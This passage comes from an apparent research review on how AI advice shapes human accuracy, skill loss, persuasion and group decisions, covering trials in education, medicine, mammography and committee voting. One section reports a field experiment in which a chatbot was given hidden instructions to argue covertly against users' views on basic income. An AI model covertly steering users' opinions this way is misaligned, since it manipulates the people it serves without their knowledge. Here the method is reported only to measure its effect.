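*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) collects several studies of how AI help affects people's later performance without it. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved immediate performance but then lowered unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui found that students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an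 assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains when it was removed.

The way people use AI may explain much of this disagreement, but people chose for themselves how to use it. Motivated students, for example, may both ask for explanations and learn more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to request help.

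Experiments that assign participants a particular kind of help provide stronger evidence. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Unrestricted AI improved students' performance during practice but reduced their later performance without help, while a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) caution that the finding of harm is sensitive to how the analysis accounts for the small number of student groups.

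Judging whether information is true may be more relevant to claims about public knowledge. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people classify news items as real or fake over a month. Accuracy was 21% higher with AI. When participants judged new items alone straight after talking to the AI, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start of the study. Their accuracy before using the AI in each session did not change significantly, although a loss of skill should have lowered it too. Reduced effort just after receiving help fits these results better, but each test had only a few items and the study had no group without AI.

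People may not notice when they have learned little. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants with AI help finished a round of a board game with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. The helped group had no reliable advantage in later rounds without help, but still rated their success higher. Someone who overestimates their unaided ability sees little reason to practice.

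### Replacing one effect with a time path

The evidence suggests that changes in reliance over time depend on feedback and on the AI's accuracy. When feedback is quick, people learn to follow the AI less if it is often wrong and more if it is nearly always right, even in the cases where it errs. When feedback is scarce, reliance tends to stay near its initial high level however accurate the AI is, and habit may increase how often people ask. Unaided skill is most at risk when people ask for finished answers and stop practicing, and least at risk when they ask for explanations or continue to do part of the work alone.

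To include these changes, the formula needs separate values for each period and a new term for lost skill. Let b₀ be alternative accuracy in a population that never adopted AI and b the corresponding figure among people who did. In each period,

effect = (b − b₀) + a[(1−e)F(1−b) − eWb]

The first term counts skill loss on every question, whether or not people ask the AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues explain that b₀ should come from people without AI in the same period, rather than from the AI users before they began, because practice, age and other changes affect both groups. They also distinguish a person who has changed from one who merely misses a useful tool. Poor performance on the day someone loses access to the AI does not by itself establish lost skill.

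This example starts with the corrected follow rates from Shaw and Nave's experiment and a b₀ of 90%. The later values are assumptions about a population that forms a habit and gets little feedback.

| | Consultation rate | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Alternative accuracy | Effect, AI wrong 5% of the time | Effect, AI wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 85% | 59% | 90% | +2.7 points | −1.9 points |
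| Year 1 | 60% | 90% | 70% | 88% | +2.3 points | −4.2 points |
| Year 3 | 70% | 95% | 80% | 85% | +2.1 points | −6.5 points |

With the more accurate AI, the benefit hardly changes, because the AI makes up for most of the lost skill. In year 3, each further point of lost skill would lower average accuracy by only about a third of a point. But people would be right 5 points less often without the AI, and this loss would not show up in a study that measured only accuracy with AI. With the less accurate AI, the harm more than triples, so results from the first session would seriously understate it.

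The reliability of a path like this depends on its later rows. Researchers could fill them in by giving a random group access to AI for a year and testing everyone several times, with and without the AI, and again some months after removing access. Until such figures exist for the population in question, an estimate should include at least two paths, one in which people learn from feedback and keep their skills and one in which reliance grows and skills decline.

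## Checking the extrapolation against field experiments

An estimate built from laboratory rates is a prediction about ordinary life, and field experiments can test it. In a field experiment, researchers randomly give some people access to an AI, then let them use or ignore it as they please. The results usually include two effects. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being given access, whether or not the person uses it. The effect among those reached is the estimated effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it:

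effect among those reached = intent-to-treat effect / increase in the share of people reached

The division is valid only if assignment affects people solely through the treatment. The two effects can differ severalfold. Only the intent-to-treat effect describes a whole population, and it does so at the level of use in the trial.

### Covert and overt persuasion in one sample

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured a field effect and a survey-experiment effect in the same people. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the team built on commercial models. In August 2026, the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks.

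For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It did so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, one of those two groups (632 people) also had a single conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

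| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-to-treat effect, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| Increase in the share of people reached | 51 points | Nearly 100 points |
| Effect among those reached, in standard deviations | 0.068 | 0.36 |

The overt effect was about ten times the covert one, but that ratio is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from zero to 0.069. If the covert effect were 0.069, the overt effect would be only five times as large.

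The gap would have looked even wider if the team had compared its field result with an ordinary online experiment. Before the launch, the team tested single conversations about basic income on 1,000 crowd workers. These conversations moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the platform's two models and 0.82 with the other, which is 16 and 24 times the covert effect. Some of that difference comes from who took part and how the conversation was set up, but it would be easy to mistake for a difference between the laboratory and daily life.

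### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The effect among those reached makes it possible to split the gap into two factors:

0.36 / 0.034 ≈ (1 / 0.51) × (0.36 / 0.068) ≈ 2.0 × 5.3

The covert arguments' limited reach accounts for a factor of two in the difference. Even if they had reached everyone, and had worked as well on the people they missed, one overt conversation would still have had five times their effect.

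Reaching people was still hard. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose basic income as the topic because it touches on work, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had seen it mentioned. The team then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for all groups, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. Abortion and immigration came up far less often than economic matters, so covert persuasion on those subjects would probably reach even fewer people.

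Delay is one of several possible causes of the remaining factor of five. The survey measured the overt effect within minutes, whereas people in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks before. About a quarter of those who answered the final survey had had a conversation with an opening for basic income within the previous 24 hours. In this subgroup, the effect among those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the figure for the full sample. The subgroup is not random, since it depends on what people chose to talk about, but the difference suggests that delay accounts for a factor of about two.

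The effect also faded in an earlier test on the same platform. The team paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly set to be either favorable to social media or balanced. The favorable version's effect on attitudes was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 about nine weeks after the instructions ended. If the overt effect on basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22 in three weeks. The team had planned a follow-up survey to measure this but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

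A factor of about 2.6 remains after allowing for reach and delay. The covert message was weaker, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat. It was also an aside in a conversation about something else. Repetition doesn't seem to have made up for this. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier conversations averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 in the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further.

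The overt figure may also be somewhat inflated. Participants answered the same questions just before and after the chat and could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Some may have changed their answers because they understood the purpose of the exercise.

### Why the ratio may not apply to advice

Dividing laboratory findings on over-reliance by ten would be a mistake, because each part of the gap between laboratory and field results changes when people ask the AI for advice.

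Reach is the clearest case, because the AI has already reached anyone who asks it a question. For advice, reach corresponds to the consultation rate, which the formula for the average effect of access already includes. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 27 points per consultation, as in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, and people consult the AI on half of their questions. The loss is then about 13 points across all the questions that the AI gets wrong. Dividing that loss by ten to account for limited reach would count it twice.

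The message is also stronger, because the reply consists mainly of the answer to a question. The social media test is a little closer to advice, since participants had to raise the subject themselves. Its initial effect was five times the covert effect on basic income. But it still measured attitudes, and the researchers chose the topic.

An estimate should specify when people will use what the AI told them. If someone asks about a drug dose and takes the drug at once, the answer's effect has had no time to fade, so an immediate measurement is appropriate. But an immediate measurement probably overstates how much one answer will affect what people believe about nutrition next year.

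### A chatbot before a hospital visit

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when people seek the advice themselves. They randomized access to a health chatbot among patients who booked appointments online at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Those given access received a link about a day before their visit and could describe their symptoms to the chatbot. The analysis covers 11,666 visits to doctors whose patients had a chance of receiving access.

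Patients used the chatbot before 17.1% of the visits for which they had access to it. Its advice was consistently more cautious about antibiotics than about diagnostic tests. When it mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 88% of the time, but it recommended tests without any caution in 94.5% of mentions. Patients brought up medication in only 11% of their messages, yet the chatbot discussed it in 59% of its replies. Unlike the chatbot that argued about basic income, it could easily introduce its advice because people had come to it with a medical problem.

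| Outcome of the visit | Average across all visits | Effect of access | Effect among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

For every 1,000 patients offered the chatbot, about 171 would use it and 46 fewer would receive a prescription. Applying the 27-point effect among users to all 1,000 would give 270 fewer, almost six times as many. The effect among users is still the right figure to compare with a laboratory experiment in which everyone sees the advice.

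A change of 27 points in a doctor's decision shows that AI can have large effects in the field. The estimate may be too high, because the hospital's message encouraging patients to use the chatbot could have influenced some who never opened the chatbot. It also applies only to the kinds of patients who chose to use the chatbot, who were younger than other patients and more often male, employed and on a first visit. If the share of users rose to 50%, the new users might respond differently, so multiplying 27 points by 50% would be a guess at the overall effect.

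Between October and December 2025, patients who had received access were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test when they visited, although this was only marginally significant. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared. The link to the chatbot expired after the first visit, so any lasting effect must come from what patients remembered or from other AI tools they used later. A forecast that applies one rate of fading to every outcome would have missed that the effect on tests outlasted the effect on prescriptions.

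Chen and colleagues also looked for effects on patients without access. They first randomly assigned some doctors to see a mixture of patients with and without access, and others to see only patients without it. Patients without access received similar care from both groups of doctors, so the doctors don't seem to have changed their general practice. However, fewer than one in ten of the mixed group's online bookings involved a chatbot user, so the result is weak evidence about clinics where most patients arrive with AI advice.

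The changes occurred mostly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' ideas, and were largely absent among those who stressed their authority. In most laboratory experiments, the participant alone decides whether to accept the advice, but in a hospital, a doctor can reject advice that a patient has accepted. The effect therefore depends only partly on how often patients follow the advice.

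The trial doesn't measure over-reliance, because the hospital recorded what doctors decided but not whether they were right. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions could mean better care, but they could also mean that some patients went without a drug they needed. The tendency to favor tests over drugs is probably not specific to one product. When the team sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, every model recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of its mentions of them, and did so much less often for drugs.

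### Mammograms in the laboratory and in screening

Breast screening allows a closer comparison because researchers have studied AI support for the same task in the laboratory and in a national program, and knew which answers were right. The results from the two settings seem to conflict.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports on 27 radiologists who rated mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the images with a correct suggestion, but only 19.8% of those with a wrong one.

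*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

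Both results can be true because they rest on different comparisons. The laboratory figures compare readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, whereas the trial compares AI support, including both right and wrong output, to ordinary practice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the laboratory researchers acknowledged having no comparison with reading without AI. Their experiment therefore can't show whether radiologists would have done better or worse without the suggestions.

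The experimenters also set the AI error rate at 30%. The last two columns of the table show the average accuracy the radiologists would reach at two error rates if they responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Average if AI is wrong 30% of the time | Average if AI is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
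| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

If all three groups were right 70% of the time on their own, an AI wrong 5% of the time would help them all, even though wrong suggestions still misled them badly. An AI wrong 30% of the time would harm the first two groups and make little difference to the third.

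The harmful result also occurs with a real AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten experienced readers from the British screening service with a commercial system and mistakes it had actually made. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI, even though it had marked all of these women.

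AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's scan that may help explain the second result. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it, although the AI had marked three areas. The AI gave those areas suspicion scores of 35% or lower, which may have reassured the readers. However, all readers saw the images first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it, and in between they may have become more reluctant to call women back, regardless of the AI. That would also explain why they missed more cancers in one set of cases and raised fewer false alarms in the other.

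The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases for this test, and the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. A rough calculation shows how a similar loss could occur in Sweden without outweighing the benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that radiologists in the Swedish trial found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. In the group without AI, another 1.76 per 1,000 were found between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in Sweden gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of those found between screenings.

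If these shares held in the group without AI, about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women would fall below the highest score. If AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity to those cancers by 32 percentage points, they would miss about 0.5 more per 1,000. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 overall in the AI group, so AI would have had to help them find about 1.9 others. The calculation mixes different groups of women and counts every cancer with a lower score as missed by the AI, although the AI can also mark suspicious areas on those scans. But it shows that AI support could make radiologists much worse at finding the cancers the AI misses and still clearly improve detection on average.

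The Swedish program also used AI differently from the experiments. The system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined how many radiologists read it. Scans with the highest score went to two radiologists and most others to one, which cut the reading workload by 44%. Because the trial tested this whole procedure, including the safeguard of a second reader for the riskiest scans, its results don't show how much radiologists relied on the AI. They may still have missed some cancers because of it.

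Laboratory and field results agree better when experimenters don't plant errors or select cases that contain them. The Radiological Society of North America describes a study in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and detected cancer more accurately with AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on medical images, online reviews, news headlines and other tasks, in which the AI was right 77% of the time.

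In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with a person and was right, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those cases. In another 13%, it disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of those cases. Access to the AI would therefore add about 7 right answers per 100 cases and remove about 3. These people relied on the AI much less than Shaw and Nave's participants did, but they still gained from it, and would have gained more by accepting more of its correct advice.

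Results from other screening programs are consistent with the Swedish trial. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar share of women called back for more tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false alarms fell. Neither study assigned women at random, so both are weaker evidence of AI's effect than the trial.

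Some AI tools in real use make many mistakes. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone tested it independently. In an analysis of more than 38,000 hospital stays, the system missed two thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A laboratory experiment in which the AI is often wrong would be realistic for such a product.

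The Swedish result is limited as a measure of benefit. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but cancers between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have appeared later or not at all. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, or how well the radiologists could read mammograms without AI afterwards.

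### Learning from a chatbot or a search engine

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) tested whether people ended up knowing more, which neither the persuasion experiment nor the hospital trial did. Participants were randomly assigned to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. Each day for eight days, they spent at least ten minutes on a new part of the subject, using their own searches or prompts, and then wrote a diary entry about how they had found information. At the end they took a test scored out of 17.

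The Google group scored 12.9 on average and the ChatGPT group 11.6, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But only 35 of the 80 people who began the study finished it, 14 with ChatGPT and 21 with Google. The reported p-value of 0.069 corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 points worse with ChatGPT to slightly better. Because so many people dropped out, the remaining groups may also have differed in motivation or ability.

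The clearest differences on single questions involved applying knowledge. For example, 57% of the ChatGPT group interpreted a nutrition label correctly, compared with 95% of the Google group. Some participants complained that ChatGPT had not shown them any real labels, which could plausibly explain the gap. But the researchers compared many questions, and a few large differences are likely to appear by chance in groups this small.

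The diaries are more informative about how people use AI outside a laboratory. Participants described checking information against another source in 19% of the Google entries and 3% of the ChatGPT entries. They mentioned judging a source's credibility in 31% of the Google entries and none of the ChatGPT entries. If people seldom check what a chatbot tells them at home, laboratory follow rates may not greatly overstate how often they follow it there, even when the experiment prevented checking. However, participants record only what they think to mention, and Google users have to choose among sources to get any answer.

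Mittal and colleagues asked the Google group to switch off AI summaries by adding a short command to every search. This gives a clean comparison between a chatbot and older search, but it doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot replaced the search engine people use now. The final test measured what people remembered, so someone who did badly on it might still plan meals well with ChatGPT open. The test is therefore better evidence about alternative accuracy over time than about the accuracy of people who keep using AI.

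### What a decisive field test would need

None of these experiments combines ordinary use, a record of when the AI was wrong, and a measure of what people believed afterwards. A decisive test of over-reliance would need all three. It would also have to last long enough for habits to form, and to detect effects on people who don't use AI themselves.

Natural use means participants choose whether to ask and what to ask. Researchers should record how people use search engines and other chatbots as well as the one under study, since a person without access to one assistant can open another. Because many people already use AI, a group with no access may be unrealistic. Researchers could instead offer free access and training to a random group, or pay a random group to avoid AI for a period, and then divide the difference in accuracy between the groups by the difference in use.

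Errors are harder to arrange because planting wrong answers about health or money for months would be unethical, but researchers could use the mistakes that ordinary systems make. They could send each question at random to one of two commercial models and later record what the other would have answered. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, about 95 of every 1,000 questions will have one right answer and one wrong answer, and chance will decide which one the person sees. Researchers could then ask people about the same questions a week later and measure how much more often they are right after seeing the right answer than after seeing the wrong one.

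Fact-checkers could start with the questions on which the models disagree. They would also have to check a random sample of the rest, because the two models may share some errors. To measure the effect of access to the AI, the researchers would still need a group that answers comparable questions using its usual sources instead. Those sources can mislead people too. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which wrong advice impaired doctors' diagnoses about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

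The test should run for at least a year, as a test for lost skill would, and should count "I don't know" answers separately from wrong ones.

Researchers could detect effects that pass between people by varying AI access between whole communities, such as towns, schools or workplaces. If they assign access to individuals instead, people without AI may hear its answers from friends who have it, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect. Researchers could give access to nobody in some communities, half the people in others and everyone in the rest. To measure the spread, they could compare people without access in the half-covered communities with people in communities where nobody has access, as the hospital trial did with doctors.

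Such a test would have to be large. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations is about

n = 15.7 / d²

Suppose the formula predicts that AI raises average accuracy by 2.7 points, as it does at the start of the example path when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. If quiz scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the effect size d is 0.18, and each group needs about 480 people to detect the effect. If only 17% of those offered access use the AI, as in the hospital, the average effect falls to 0.46 points and each group needs about 17,000 people.

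Assigning whole communities raises the required sample again, because people in the same place resemble one another. For communities of 100 people, a correlation of 0.02 between members multiplies the required sample by 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about three. Each group would then need about 50,000 people in 500 communities. Measuring people several times before the experiment starts can reduce the required sample. In the persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, adjusting for such measurements roughly halved the margin of error, as quadrupling the number of participants would. Quiz scores probably vary more from one occasion to the next than political attitudes do, so the reduction would be smaller.

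Before the field experiment begins, the researchers should publish the effect they expect from laboratory data, with a range and the rates used to calculate it. If the result falls outside the range, they can compare each assumed rate with the observed rate to see which assumption failed.

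## Combining individuals when their errors are shared

The estimates so far describe how often the average person is right. Juries, committees and electorates combine many people's judgments into one, so their accuracy also depends on whether their members make the same mistakes. An AI can make every member of a group more accurate but the majority decision less accurate if it leads members to make the same mistakes.

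### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote finds the right answer. His jury theorem, as Karge (2026) states it in *Bridging Dependence*, applies to an odd number of people who choose between two options and are each right with the same probability p, above one half. If their errors are independent, the majority is right more often the larger the group, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For n people, the probability of a correct majority is

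P = Σ_(k > n/2) [n! / (k!(n−k)!)] × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k)

Each term is the probability that exactly k people are right. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger group fails only if at least 51 people are wrong, but the number wrong is usually within about 10 of the expected 40.

Independence means that, on any given question, one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A shared source breaks this condition. Karge models such a source as an "opinion leader" whom each person copies with some probability, otherwise using their own judgment. An AI can be an opinion leader in this sense.

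In the group of 101, let each person copy, with probability one half, an AI that is right 80% of the time. There are two cases:

- When the AI is right, the half who copy it are right, and so are 60% of the rest. In total 80% are right, and the majority is almost certainly right.
- When the AI is wrong, only people who don't copy it can be right. That is 60% of one half, or 30%, and the majority is almost certainly wrong.

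Average individual accuracy rises from 60% to 70% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%), but majority accuracy falls from 98% to about 80%, the accuracy of the AI. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same limit for advertising and other common influences, where one highly influential source can cap a group's accuracy no matter how large the group is.

| Probability of copying the AI | Average individual | Majority of 101 | Majority of 10,001 |
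|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 16.7% (one in six) | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 64% | 87% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

A large group can withstand the AI's errors if more than half its members are still right when the AI is wrong. Here that requires (1 − copying rate) × 60% to exceed 50%, so the copying rate must stay below one in six. The threshold is sharp only for very large groups, and a group of 101 loses some accuracy even at a copying rate of 10%.

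The AI's accuracy doesn't affect this threshold, but it determines how often the majority is wrong when copying exceeds it. If the AI were right 99% of the time and half the people copied it, the majority of 101 would be right 99% of the time, slightly more than without the AI. Small groups can benefit from a much less accurate AI, because their majorities are less accurate without it. With the 80% accurate AI and a copying rate of one half, a majority of three is right 76% of the time, up from 65%. The same AI and copying rate improve accuracy in groups of up to 17 but reduce it in groups of 19 or more.

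The threshold for copying is higher for people who are more accurate on their own. If their accuracy on their own is b, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2b), which is 44% for people who would be right 90% of the time. The copying rate is the consultation rate multiplied by how often people who would have been right follow a wrong answer. With a consultation rate of one half and the corrected 59% from Shaw and Nave's experiment, the copying rate is about 30%, which is above the threshold for people who would be right 60% of the time but below it for those who would be right 90% of the time.

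The copying rate can also cross the threshold over time. In the earlier example of a population that forms a habit and gets little feedback, the rate rises to 42% in year 1, below that year's threshold of 43%. By year 3 it is 56%, above a threshold of 41%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the average person in year 3 is still about 2 percentage points more accurate than without it, but a majority vote of a large group would now fail on the 5% of questions the AI gets wrong.

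The usual measure of shared error is error correlation, which is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. Karge shows that when the source is exactly as accurate as the people who copy it, the correlation equals the square of the copying rate. A copying rate of one in six then produces a correlation of only 0.03, which is too small to notice between two people but can be enough to undermine a large majority.

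### Averaging numerical estimates

The same conflict arises when a group averages its members' estimates of a quantity. Let each person's typical error be 20 and the AI's be 10, with all errors independent and no general tendency to guess too high or too low. Averages of squared errors are easy to calculate. If everyone gives the AI's figure a weight w (the weight of advice), the expected squared errors are

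individual: (1−w)² × 400 + w² × 100

average of n people: (1−w)² × 400/n + w² × 100

When people give equal weight to their own estimate and the AI's, an individual's squared error falls from 400 to 125. But the squared error of a 100-person average rises from 4 to 26, because averaging cancels most of the individuals' own errors but not the AI error they all share.

The AI is much more accurate than any one person, so an individual does best by giving its estimate 80% of the weight. But the AI's best weight in the crowd's average is about 4%, because the crowd is already more accurate than the AI. People who rely on the AI exactly as much as its accuracy warrants can therefore make the average less accurate, and training them to use it better would not help. The problem disappears if they record their own estimates first and someone combines the AI's estimate with their average once, at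 the end.

### Human errors were never independent

These examples assume that the members of a crowd err independently, but members of real crowds don't. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that shared information sources and opinion leaders can erode or even reverse a majority's advantage, although it can survive limited correlation. People also make the same errors without any contact, because some questions mislead almost everyone.

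This can change the sign of the result. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones, and half of the questions are of each kind. Average accuracy is again 60%, but a majority vote of 101 people is right only on the easy questions. If each person copies the same AI with probability one half, and the AI is right 80% of the time on both kinds, average accuracy rises to 70%, as before. Majority accuracy rises too, from 50% to just over 80%. Data on individuals alone can't distinguish this case from the one in which majority accuracy fell.

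The same applies to numerical estimates. If people's estimates have a squared error of 400, and a quarter of that comes from a bias they all share, the average of 100 people's estimates has a squared error of 103, instead of the 4 it would have if their errors were independent. Averaging this with the estimate of an AI that is about as accurate as the crowd, but has unrelated errors, halves the squared error to 51. If the AI had learned the same bias from human writing, the squared error would stay at about 101, because both would be wrong in the same direction.

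The objection is therefore right that an independent crowd is the wrong baseline, but that doesn't mean AI is harmless. The majority can be right more often when a population has several mediocre sources than when it has a single good one. Suppose there are five news outlets that are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors. If each of the 101 people copies a randomly chosen outlet with probability one half, and is otherwise right 60% of the time, individuals are right 65% of the time and the majority about 90%. Replacing the outlets with one AI that is right 80% of the time raises individual accuracy to 70% but lowers majority accuracy to 80%.

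### When a society votes or averages

Collective accuracy matters only where something combines people's judgments. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, list juries, hospital tumor boards, investment syndicates and academic hiring committees as examples. Forecasting platforms also publish a median or average of their users' predictions. Elections combine votes too, but voters decide partly on values and interests. Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) stress in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, so it does not cover a vote on whether a policy is fair.

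Many of the questions people ask an AI are never put to a vote, and for these average accuracy is the appropriate measure. If a million people each decide whether to take a medicine, each person's result depends on their own choice rather than the majority's, and a rise in individual accuracy from 60% to 70% means 100,000 more right decisions.

Shared errors can still matter there, because they make many people wrong at the same time. Without the AI, about 400,000 of the million are wrong on every question. With it, 200,000 are wrong on four questions out of five and 700,000 on the fifth. The average falls to 300,000, but some harms grow faster than the number of people who are wrong. A bank can survive if a few thousand customers believe a false rumor, but it might not survive if most of its customers believe it on the same day.

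### Committees of medical trainees

He and colleagues tested collective accuracy directly in two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical trainees learned to tell cancerous from benign growths on lung scans. In the first, 336 trainees took a workshop and then judged 30 scans. Half had AI help in the workshop, and half had it while judging the scans, in all four combinations. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

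The researchers then formed every committee of three within each group, took its majority vote, and compared the result with what three equally accurate people would achieve if their errors were independent. The last column shows the actual gain from voting divided by the gain that independent errors would have produced.

| AI help | Average individual | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent | Share of possible gain |
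|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 35% |
| While judging | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 76% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 26% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 79% |

The trainees without AI already shared many errors, so voting achieved only about a third of its potential. AI help during the task made individuals more accurate. It also made their remaining errors less alike, the opposite of what one would expect from the 101-person example.

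One reason is that the AI corrected a mistake the trainees shared. Committees without AI wrongly called 41.5% of the benign growths cancerous, compared with 13.2% for committees whose members had AI only while judging. The committees with AI also missed somewhat more cancers, 21.6% instead of 17.5%. The trainees didn't copy the AI's mistakes very often. On the five scans it got wrong, those who had AI only while judging disagreed with it 67% of the time, so on average a majority vote would have overruled its errors, even in a large committee.

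Whether the majority avoided the AI's errors depended on the setting. Trainees could see the scan themselves, the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, and the top 3% of performers received a reward. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people had nothing to check the AI against and copied almost all of its answers, so their majority would have repeated its errors.

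AI help given only during training had a less favorable result. It raised individual accuracy by 3 points but slightly increased the gap between actual committees and independent ones, from 5.1 to 6.4 points. He and colleagues suggest that the training led people to approach scans more uniformly. The evidence for a wider gap is thin, because the reported significance tests compare thousands of simulated committees drawn from the same trainees and 30 scans. They don't show that the difference would recur with other people or scans.

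The second experiment, with 240 other trainees, produced a similar pattern. Trainees who had AI help on 15 scans judged the next 15 alone and were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for those who had never had AI. Their committees achieved about 68% of the possible gain, compared with 45% for committees of trainees who had never had AI. The group therefore still benefited after the AI help ended, at least within one session.

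These committees existed only in the analysis, and their members never discussed a scan. A committee of three is also small enough to gain from an AI that would harm a large electorate. The experiment is good evidence about second opinions in a hospital but much weaker evidence about public opinion.

### Keeping human and AI judgments separate

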